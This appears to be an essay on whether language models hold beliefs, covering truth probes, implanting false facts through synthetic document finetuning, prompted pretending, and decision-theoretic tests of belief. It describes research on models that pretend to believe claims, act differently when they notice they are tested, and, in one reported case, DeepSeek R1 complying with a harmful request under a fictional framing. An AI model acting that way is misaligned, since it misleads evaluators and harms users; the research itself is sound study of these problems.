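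Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity depended on the training data, and truth directions became consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on diverse sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted uniformity to provide assurance about subjects outside the training data, but this result provides only limited assurance, as did Ying and colleagues' probes.

Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief according to some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which requires only a limited causal role. That conclusion is reasonable, but a functionalist in Lewis's tradition would also expect a belief to combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. A representation could meet all four standards reasonably well even if no one has tested whether the model draws such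 inferences from it.

### From a feature to a belief

A truth direction also doesn't identify what a belief is about. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to identify attitudes toward propositions, and that finding concepts inside a model is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents the proposition that a war has started might believe it, have it as a goal, or be supposing it to work out what would follow.

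Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a record of a system's attitudes as they change. In his simplified example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He includes states of systems that may have no mind, such as a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. He does this so that researchers can study what a system represents without first settling whether it has beliefs in the full sense.

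Many current methods find only concepts, not beliefs. Researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model wrote about the bridge obsessively. This is evidence of a concept, since the direction both responds to the bridge and affects what the model writes. It doesn't show whether the model believes anything in particular about the bridge, such as that it is open.

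Some experiments do identify a proposition. In one that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to decode which tiles were on which squares. When they changed the activation for "black tile on e4" to the one for "white tile on e4", the network made moves that suited a white tile there. The probe identifies what the activation represents, and the intervention shows that the network uses that representation. Another method detects names and countries separately, then decodes which ones the model has bound together. It can recover "Greg lives in Italy" from a text that also mentions other people and places.

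A researcher using an ordinary truth probe gives the model a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and assumes that the activation at the full stop has that proposition as its content. The probe then has to identify the model's attitude to the proposition, but a high output might mean either that the model believes it or that the model is supposing it for the sake of argument. A functionalist would tell these apart by looking at what the state does outside the argument. If a model supposes that Paris is in Spain, it may conclude that the Louvre is in Spain too, but if asked to book a hotel in Paris, it should still book one in France. Marks and Tegmark's intervention can't separate the two attitudes, because a model might label a sentence "TRUE" in either case.

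Chalmers also distinguishes active judgments from inactive beliefs. A model that believes Paris is in France should still believe it while answering questions about chemistry. In a neural network, active judgments would be in the activations and inactive beliefs in the parameters. Probes and steering along a truth direction concern only active judgments, so if most of a model's beliefs are inactive at any moment, these methods can reach them only by prompting the model to consider each one.

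Researchers can change the weights instead. In an experiment Chalmers describes, they edited GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see it, the kind of practical consequence a belief should have. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

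## Is it enough that a model behaves as if a claim were true?

The edited GPT-J model had some, but not all, of the dispositions of someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. To decide whether it had the belief, a dispositionalist would look only at those dispositions, regardless of how the model stores the claim. Researchers can study a model's dispositions by giving it a false belief and seeing how widely the belief affects its behavior.

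False beliefs are useful for studying this question because they separate what a model believes from what is true. For example, researchers might convince a model that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F.

### Implanting a false fact

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then writes thousands of documents that fit the description, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters. Researchers finetune an existing model on these documents, which means training it further to predict their text, as in its original training. The model encounters the claim as it encountered most of what it learned earlier, in text written as if the claim were true, rather than in an instruction to accept it.

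In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in language models, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, contradict basic knowledge. Others are technical errors that a non-expert might miss, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest are false accounts of recent events, from before or after the model's training data ended. For each fact, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Adding the web pages made models less likely to bring up the implanted claim when answering questions that had little to do with it.

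They compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they put the claim in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 20 versions that were as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they changed the parameters that link a subject to one of its attributes, much as in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

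Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. A deep belief in this sense affects related tasks, persists when challenged, and resembles a true statement in the model's activations.

### Using the claim and defending it

To test whether a model uses a claim, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model with the false belief about cakes had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The researchers excluded ambiguous answers from the scores.

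Models given claims through SDF or a prompt usually went on to use them, except for the most implausible ones. Mechanistic editing mostly failed to make models use the claims. One false claim was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the SDF model and the prompted model both recommended them and cited the invented research on traders. The edited model discussed both sides without mentioning that research.

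Some of these differences would not have shown up in direct questions alone. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in related tasks. They had learned to repeat the claim without connecting it to much else they had learned.

The researchers then warned the models that their training had included something false and told them to answer according to what they actually believed. In other tests, they asked the models to find the error in a text that stated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most SDF beliefs survived, but prompted models often abandoned theirs. For example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment in August 2022 that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, but the implanted claim was that it had passed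 by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model answered that voters had defeated it.

The debates were not always a demanding test. In the published debate about Kansas, the second model mostly argued that a margin of 52 to 48 was too narrow to change the law so quickly. Even a weakly held belief could survive this argument, since a narrow majority is still a majority. Better evidence had more effect, and belief in the implanted claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. But search results supporting false claims also weakened the original model's belief in the truth, by about the same amount for most kinds of fact. Belief depth is measured against ordinary knowledge, so an implanted belief isn't shallow just because it gives way to strong evidence.

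More reasoning didn't remove the beliefs either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason at greater length about whether its knowledge was reliable. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of responses in any subject.

Slocum and colleagues added a note to the top of every synthetic document stating that it was there to make language models believe something false. When they asked a model directly, it easily recognized from the note that the documents were false. Training on them still implanted all but the most implausible claims about as well as training on documents without the note. A person who read 40,000 documents with that warning would probably not believe them. This difference doesn't matter to a dispositionalist, who considers only the resulting dispositions. A functionalist who includes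 the usual causes of a belief in its role has some reason to hesitate to call the result a belief, since reading documents labeled as false would not normally produce one.

### Why prompted facts pass the truth probe

Slocum and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to true and false statements of general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the fact it had replaced as false. SDF claims usually passed, except for the most implausible ones. Prompted claims usually passed too, even though the models often gave them up when challenged.

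The successes support truth probes in one respect, because they show that a probe's output can change when training changes the model. A probe fitted to facts might only have learned to detect what is true in the world, or what people widely accept. Neither possibility explains why the probe classifies "cakes bake at 450°F" as true after SDF, since the claim is false and few people accept it.

The result for prompted claims suggests that a probe may be detecting what the model is treating as true in the current conversation. A probe reads activations from a particular text, but a disposition also includes what the model would do if the text continued differently. For example, the prompted model might drop the claim if it were then warned that some of the information in the text was false, and its activations before the warning needn't reveal this.

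Slocum and colleagues rely on the behavior here, interpreting the collapse as a sign that the model "knows" the prompted claims are false. But the model might have believed the prompt for a while and then stopped believing it. Someone who learns a surprising fact from a trusted source, and then hears that some of their information is wrong, may sensibly return to what they thought before. Either way, the belief would be much less stable than the model's ordinary knowledge, and belief depth is meant to measure that stability.

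A stricter probe did separate most implanted claims from ordinary knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They fitted probes to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes missed only the most plausible SDF claims, which were all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five false accounts of earlier events. According to the paper's introduction, prompted claims have representations distinct from those of real knowledge, which matches the stricter probe's results but not the standard probe's.

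But the stricter probe may have detected something other than disbelief. The researchers found that such a probe used features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent implanted claims partly as suppositions. It also used features that respond to what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up on these.

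### A model with two laws of gravity

Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant a false inverse-cube law of gravity in a model. Under this law, doubling the distance from a planet's center makes gravity an eighth as strong, instead of a quarter. After SDF, the model used the law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was false in it, the model identified the law as false.

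Schwitzgebel's dispositional account allows that neither of these reveals what the model really believes. His *In Between* (2001) argues that people are often in states where it isn't quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. His *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives the example of someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but tends to act as if their own race were superior.

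This follows from his view of belief, which he summarizes in *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015). To believe something is to match, to an appropriate degree, a "dispositional stereotype" of someone who believes it. The model matches part of the stereotype for the inverse-cube law and violates another part. Once we have described what it does in each kind of case, there is no further fact about whether it believes the law.

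Moore and Botterill explain that Schwitzgebel contrasts "superficial" accounts like his own, which identify belief with such patterns, with "deep" accounts, which identify it with whatever causes them. A representationalist would ask what causes the model's split. The model may have stored both laws, one from its original training and one from the synthetic documents, and the wording of the task may determine which it retrieves. A middling credence in the inverse-cube law is a less likely explanation, because an unsure model should hedge on both tasks instead of using the law in one and rejecting it in the other.

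The idea of two stored laws is close to the fragmentation view, which *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) takes from the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. On this view, different contexts can bring out different beliefs, and a person has no single body of beliefs that is equally available for every purpose. For example, someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" may have no trouble writing "dreamt". Applied to gravity, the view implies that the model believes the inverse-cube law when solving problems and the inverse-square law when checking texts.

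If the model's beliefs are fragmented by task, it should fairly consistently use the inverse-cube law in new physics problems and reject it in new texts. If its answers vary unpredictably among problems of the same kind, its belief is better described as "in between". Researchers would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that the wording of the question leads the model to reject the law. Asking what is false in a text implies that something is, and the law of gravity is an obvious candidate. They could make the comparison fairer by asking the model to check a mixture of correct and incorrect texts without saying which are which.

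The split may also have little to do with SDF. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that how much a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on its content, not on where the model got it. The inverse-square law appears throughout physics, so a model that adopts a different law has many more opportunities to contradict itself than one that adopts a false claim about a golfer's career.

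### "Behaves as if it does"

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) explicitly adopt a behavioral standard. When they write that a model believes a fact, they "mean that it behaves as if it does". They wanted to build a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt, because ordinary SDF requires a new round of training for each new set of claims. Such a model could be useful in safety tests. A model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested, and researchers would like to see what it does when it believes it isn't.

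They finetuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the slot. Then they put new facts in the slot and measured the belief rate, the fraction of responses in which the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source, in either its answer or its written reasoning. Responses with phrases such as "the provided facts state that" didn't count, because a person wouldn't say that about something they simply knew.

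The rule makes a large difference. In one experiment with 80 new facts, the original model went along with the claim in the slot in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. The new facts came from the same source as the training facts, which probably helped, and rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

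Harder questions showed that the beliefs were shallower than those from ordinary SDF. One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and stands in the Himalayas. A model that believed this should estimate a high elevation for Canada's capital. It should also object when asked which ferries have the best view of New York's skyline, because the question assumes that the city is on the coast. The model usually did nearly as well as ordinary SDF models at such estimates. It did worse than they did on questions that assumed the truth, and it gave in more often when a user insisted it was wrong.

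Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, to stop the model from citing the prompt. A response earned a reward of 1 if it treated the claim as true and never mentioned its source, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose further and matched that of ordinary SDF in some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without strengthening its belief in the claim, which makes the measure harder to trust.

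To check, they used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation in a middle layer into the words it makes the model more likely to output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model processed an answer based on the claim. In the original model, these words came up much more strongly when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. In the finetuned model, they came up no more strongly for a false claim than for a true one.

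This is evidence that the finetuned model isn't rejecting the claim while asserting it, but a model that only supposed the claim was true might produce the same result. The training also weakened these signals for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, though less than for statements in the slot, so part of the change may not reflect belief in particular claims.

Using activations as a check seems inconsistent with defining belief as behaving as if a claim were true, because under that definition behavior can't be misleading about belief. Yet Sutradhar and Roger write that behavioral tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that has only learned to follow it. For claims about the model's own situation, they measured only behavior and declined to say that the model believed the claims.

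The two positions are consistent if "behaves" includes what the model would do in untested situations. The activations are then evidence about that behavior, as a probe's results can be for a dispositionalist. Sutradhar and Roger come close to saying this when they conclude from the lens that the model's behavior may be representative of what it would do if the claim were true.

### Belief and acceptance

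A model could also act on a claim because it accepts the claim. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "acceptance" for treating a claim as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. Suppose a builder estimates that repairing a roof will cost between $8,000 and $12,000. The owners may accept, when planning their budget, that the repair will cost $12,000, although they believe the bill will be lower. They will save that amount and put off other spending, as they would if they believed the repair would cost $12,000.

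Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't tell acceptance from belief. A state of acceptance can affect what a model writes, apply to many subjects, and fit reasonably well with the model's other states. It could therefore meet many of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief-like representation.

Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. If the roof owners had to lend any unspent money to an unreliable cousin, they might budget $10,000 instead, although they had learned nothing new about the roof. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe models in many settings, varying the instructions, question wording, available tools and earlier conversation.

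They also recommend severe tests, meaning tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Asking a model what temperature to bake a cake at is not a severe test of whether it believes 450°F, because a model that accepted the figure without believing it would give the same answer. A test is more severe when acting on the false claim would hurt someone, because a model that only accepted the claim would then have a reason to drop it.

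Slocum and colleagues ran a test of this kind, with scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm. They compared SDF models with a model instructed to pretend the claim was true. For technical errors and false accounts of earlier events, the instructed model dropped the claim much more often than the SDF models did. This is good evidence that the SDF models were not pretending.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a case that looks more like acceptance. The researchers used SDF to teach the model that a certain claim is false but that "Qwen3" believes it. The model acted on the claim to a moderate extent when doing so was harmless, but much less when it would have harmed the user. Since the documents said the claim was false, there is also an obvious reason why the model might go along with it without believing it.

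Fragmentation complicates the test for acceptance. If beliefs can vary between contexts, variation alone doesn't show that a model lacks them, so researchers would have to find out what the variation depends on. If a model drops a claim whenever mistakes would have serious consequences, it probably only accepts the claim. The claim could be a fragmented belief if the model uses it in one kind of task but not in another where mistakes matter about as much. The gravity case fits fragmented belief better, because the researchers changed the task and not the consequences of a mistake.

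Friedman and Duede don't rule out a probe that detects acceptance, but they think designing its training data would be a research project in itself. Slocum and colleagues found features for hypothetical scenarios, which suggest a place to start. Researchers could collect a model's activations when it has strong evidence for a claim and when it is told to assume the same claim, then test whether a probe can distinguish the two. They would still need to observe the model's behavior to check that the instructions had produced acceptance and not belief.

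Friedman and Duede also think that many practical questions can be answered without deciding whether models have beliefs. They discuss an experiment in which researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models read about a subject or debated it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Someone deciding how to use such a model needs to know about the shift, whether or not the views are beliefs.

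### Behavior that is trained or staged

The main objection to relying on behavior is that a model can act as if a claim were true without believing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* demonstrates this by prompting Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. The prompted model scored 100% on all four measures of belief from earlier work on synthetic document finetuning (SDF): two kinds of multiple-choice question, open questions, and a choice between the false claim and the true one after reasoning about both. A model finetuned on 10,000 documents about honey scored lower.

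One reply discussed in the post is that this is like fooling a pregnancy test by adding hormones to the sample. A test can be accurate in normal use even if someone can cheat it on purpose, and models normally answer straightforward questions according to what they believe. The author accepts this reply for models that nobody has tried to change, but not for research on implanting beliefs. Researchers in that field keep whatever methods score well, and a method that accidentally taught models to pretend would score very well.

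Slocum and colleagues therefore tested pretending directly. A model instructed to pretend did well on ordinary questions but poorly when also told to scrutinize its beliefs. SDF models mostly passed both tests. In the honey experiment, however, combining the instruction to pretend with a warning about false finetuning still produced scores of nearly 100%. Pretending models may differ in which instruction they follow when two conflict, so a single warning does not reliably expose them.

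Training can also produce the behavior in one setting but not in others. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false claim was true, followed by answers that treated the claim as true throughout. When they removed the instruction, the model went back to answering truthfully. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not what it says when answering normally.

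Raising the stakes doesn't always stop a model from pretending either. The same author gave R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, a prompt that described a situation at Anthropic and labeled it as fictional. R1 noted the fiction in its reasoning but still complied with a harmful request, as its role required. A model that sticks to a false claim when its answer would be harmful may therefore believe the claim, or it may be playing a role in which harm doesn't matter.

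A dispositionalist can reply that these models were never disposed to act like believers in general, because each would have behaved differently without the instruction or with better questions. On this view, the researchers only tested too few situations. They could, for example, teach a model 100 false facts, reward it for identifying 50 of them as false, and see whether it then identified the other 50. The reward would give a model that had only been acting as if the facts were true an incentive to stop. If it identified the other 50, it must have kept some information that set the false facts apart.

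This reply works as long as the model would drop the pretense under some conditions. Suppose instead that it would keep up the pretense whatever anyone asked, offered or threatened, while something inside it still marked the claim as false without ever affecting its behavior. A dispositionalist who counts only outward behavior would have to say that the model believes the claim. Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism could avoid that conclusion if the model also had private reactions of the kind a disbeliever has. A representationalist could say that the model doesn't believe the claim, but would have to explain why an internal mark that never affects behavior counts as disbelief.

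## Is a belief whatever best predicts a model's choices?

Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella, shuts the car windows and puts off painting the fence. A dispositionalist can list these actions as typical of the belief. An interpretationist explains why they belong together. Each makes sense for a person who thinks it will rain and wants to keep things dry. On this view, researchers find out what a model believes by looking for beliefs and desires that would make its choices reasonable and predict its next ones.

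### The interpretationist criterion

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). By their criterion, which Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a model believes that Paris is in France if and only if treating it as a rational agent with that belief and suitable desires predicts what it does "sufficiently well".

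This criterion differs from a bare list of dispositions because it requires rationality. If a model recommends kidney tests for exactly those patients whose names begin with a vowel, someone with a full list of its dispositions could predict its recommendations perfectly, but no sensible belief about kidneys would make this a rational way to help patients.

An interpreter could still make the model's choices look rational by attributing to it the belief that vowels cause kidney disease. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that one can rationalize any behavior by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. He sees no way to avoid some normative standard, such as the beliefs a rational agent ought to form in the circumstances. That standard is close to the version of charity that Lewis used for Karl.

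Interpretationism remains a near relative of narrow dispositionalism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that both make the conditions for belief publicly observable, and that many dispositionalists also think belief and desire have to be defined together. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism doesn't require a particular neuron for each belief, and doesn't require the system to be intelligent or conscious. (Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for a state that meets the interpretationist's definition, which leaves open whether it is a belief.)

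To test a model against this criterion, researchers have to define "rational" and "sufficiently well" precisely. Two studies co-authored by Wilder use decision theory to do so.

### What a diagnosis reveals beyond the reported probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain illness and, in a separate conversation, asked the same models to diagnose the patient. They wanted to know whether a roughly rational agent could hold the reported probabilities as its beliefs and still make those diagnoses.

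They assumed very little about what a model wants. For each possible action, an agent with belief p that the patient is sick has an expected utility:

EU(action) = p × u(action, sick) + (1 − p) × u(action, healthy)

Here u is the value the agent places on taking the action when the patient is sick or healthy. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Yamin and colleagues allowed a less exact agent, which chooses the probabilities q of its actions to maximize

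sum of q(action) × EU(action) − C(q)

The cost C can make the agent hedge, choose somewhat randomly or stay close to a default policy. Neither u nor C has to be known.

The patient's age, symptoms and test results affect these formulas only through p. Two patients with the same p therefore have the same chance of each diagnosis, even if one of them is sick and the other is healthy:

Pr(diagnosis | p, sick) = Pr(diagnosis | p, healthy)

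By Bayes' theorem, it follows that

Pr(sick | p, diagnosis) = Pr(sick | p)

So once an observer knows the agent's belief, the agent's diagnosis shouldn't add any information about whether the patient is sick. If it does, the agent had evidence about the illness that its reported probability didn't reflect.

The derivation assumes that the agent's values don't depend on the patient's details. Without this assumption, an interpreter could say that the model wanted to give each patient whatever diagnosis it gave. Any behavior would then count as rational, even if the model had no beliefs about illness.

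Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. It diagnoses heart disease in 40 of the 100.

| | Sick | Healthy | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A:** diagnosed | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| **Model A:** not diagnosed | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| **Model B:** diagnosed | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| **Model B:** not diagnosed | 10 | 50 | 17% |

Model A passes because the patients it diagnoses are no more likely to be sick than the others. Model B fails because it reported 30% for everyone, yet its diagnoses partly separate the sick from the healthy, so they reflect information that its reported probability doesn't.

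The test allows for inaccurate beliefs, which people can sincerely hold. If 60 of the 100 patients were sick, a report of 30% would be badly wrong, but a model would still pass as long as 60% of the patients in each of its rows were sick.

A model could also pass by reporting random probabilities and making random diagnoses, so Yamin and colleagues added a second condition. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices must shift toward actions that are worth more when the patient is sick. They proved that a model meets both conditions exactly when some near-rational agent, with some set of values, could hold the reported beliefs and behave the same way. They describe their work as a way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard without looking inside the model.

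#### The violations

The researchers tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, and the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers used the reported probability alone, then the probability and the model's action together, to predict whether each patient was sick. Including the action reduced prediction error by 15% on average for Llama, but by only 5–6% for the other three models. The reduction was largest for heart disease, averaging 16%, and almost zero for diabetes in three of the four models.

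The models did better on the other condition. In nine combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the reported probability rose. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and only the combination of Llama and fever violated it.

A failure means that the reported number doesn't fully summarize what guides the model's decisions. It doesn't show that the model has no belief or is hiding one. Suppose a model's estimates vary between conversations, so that it sometimes reports 30% for a patient it usually puts at 10%, and sometimes reports 30% for a patient it usually puts at 50%. In a new conversation, it is more likely to diagnose the second patient. The diagnosis then carries information that the 30% doesn't, even if the model acted on its estimate in each conversation. Yamin and colleagues collected reports and diagnoses in separate conversations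 to keep one from influencing the other, so this variation may have caused some of the violations.

The results also show that a model's probabilities can guide its choices without being consistent with each other. If a model gives a 20% chance of illness to patients with chest pain and 10% to those without, and estimates that half of patients have chest pain, it should give a 15% chance when it isn't told whether a patient has chest pain. The models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here.

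### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder assume that any single answer is a noisy sign of a belief. They infer the belief from many answers, rather than treating the reported probability as the belief, and then test whether the inferred belief predicts the remaining answers.

The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the models read a patient's profile and decided whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In another, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

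For every case, they collected 16 outputs. Three were judgments of probability: a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. One was a plain decision, such as whether to test the patient. The other 12 were decisions with stated rules or payoffs, in three framings that should lead to the same choice:

| Act if the probability is at least | Accept a bet that loses 1 point or wins | Treat a missed case as worse than a false alarm by a factor of |
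|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 points | 2 |
| 20% | 4 points | 4 |
| 10% | 9 points | 9 |
| 5% | 19 points | 19 |

For example, someone who thinks a bet has a 10% chance of winning 9 points and a 90% chance of losing 1 expects to break even, since 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. They should accept the bet if they think the chance of winning is any higher.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that each case has one hidden number z, from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the model's credence. For a yes-or-no decision, z affects the choice through a logistic link:

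logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)) and β > 0

The constants α and β can differ between decisions, but they stay the same across cases. The model's effective threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no. A larger β makes the switch from no to yes sharper.

Suppose α = 4.4 and β = 2 for the decision to test a patient. The threshold is then about 10%. At z = 0.05, logit(z) is −2.94, so the formula gives 4.4 − 5.88 = −1.48, which corresponds to a 19% chance of recommending the test. At z = 0.20, logit(z) is −1.39, and the chance is 84%.

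The method fixes the scale of z by requiring it to equal the average probability a model reports. Without such restrictions, the exercise would be meaningless, because a single real number can encode any pattern of behavior if the decoding formula is complicated enough.

#### How well the number predicted

The researchers fitted the constants on some cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgments alone and predicted all 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

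The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores tracked general capability fairly closely. In the weakest models, a higher z still made "yes" more likely, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a definite threshold.

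Several results would have counted against describing the strong models as believers. The probability judgments might have been little help in predicting the decisions. Predicting the outputs might have required a separate number for each kind of question, or an irregular curve instead of the simple link. Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden number and a more flexible curve, and neither detectably improved the predictions.

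The researchers also ran a harder test, on new kinds of decision. They fitted the constants in two of the framings and two of the domains, then predicted choices in the remaining framing and domain. The predictions remained accurate for the best models, with AUCs close to 1, but became much worse for weaker models. Whatever linked the weaker models' answers in one setting therefore didn't carry over well to another.

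For the best models, the plain numerical report achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of z inferred from all the other answers. This fits Yamin and colleagues' finding that the strongest models' reports are close but imperfect. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions carried information about the truth beyond z, and the average relative violation was below 5% for highly capable models. But this check was less strict than Yamin and colleagues' test, because the decisions had helped determine z.

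### Bets against the stated probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*: models on a betting market often didn't even bet in the same direction as their beliefs. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if a team wins costs 40 cents. A model that gives the team a 60% chance should buy the ticket. If it bets against the team instead, it seems not to believe its own estimate.

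Pal and colleagues also tested how models change their probabilities when they get new evidence. If a model gives a claim a 20% chance and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, Bayes' theorem implies that its odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. The models' stated probabilities differed from the correct update by up to 30% on average. These problems appeared even in models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task, so a model's knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee that its beliefs and actions will be consistent.

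In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. Those models could still make large errors.

The disagreement about bets is partly over what counts as a failure. Suppose a model reports a 40% chance that a patient has kidney disease but declines a bet on it that would win 2 points or lose 1. The bet is favorable because the break-even probability is 33.3%. A test like Pal and colleagues' would therefore count the choice as inconsistent. But if the model always declines such bets when it reports less than 50% and accepts them when it reports more, Smolin and Wilder's method would fit a threshold of 50% and correctly predict its next choice from its report.

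Weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study behaved somewhat like this, often needing a higher probability to act when the action was a bet. The strongest models mostly lacked this difference, and their thresholds were also closest to those in the instructions. Some of what Pal and colleagues found may therefore have faded as models improved, although the two studies used different tasks.

A model with a fixed but mistaken betting threshold only partly meets Goldstein and Lederman's criterion. Its choices are predictable, but the prediction doesn't assume that the model is fully rational. An interpreter could still treat it as rational by attributing to it a dislike of risk, which is common in people. No such preference would explain a model that bets in the wrong direction unpredictably, so its bets would be evidence against the beliefs it states.

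A standard strict enough to rule out belief over a few ambiguities or inconsistencies is also hard to defend, because by that standard most people would have few beliefs. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) reports that an audience member objected to the word "beliefs" in a talk about models' medical decisions. The speaker replied that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent.

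Inconsistency is stronger evidence against a belief when the answers follow no stable pattern. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) measured how often models contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, using questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. Models finetuned on narrow tasks, which researchers often use to study particular kinds of misbehavior, typically did so a great deal, including on questions about AI safety and their own inner states. An interpretationist would have little reason to treat either of two contradictory answers as such a model's belief.

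### Stated reasons and actual ones

A model's explanation of a choice can also conflict with what best predicts that choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one theme, models chose between drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, aiming for the best outcome for patients after five years. The other themes were public policy and software.

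From each model's choices on 400 problems, in several orderings, they estimated how much weight it gave each attribute:

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + sum of β × (rating of A − rating of B)

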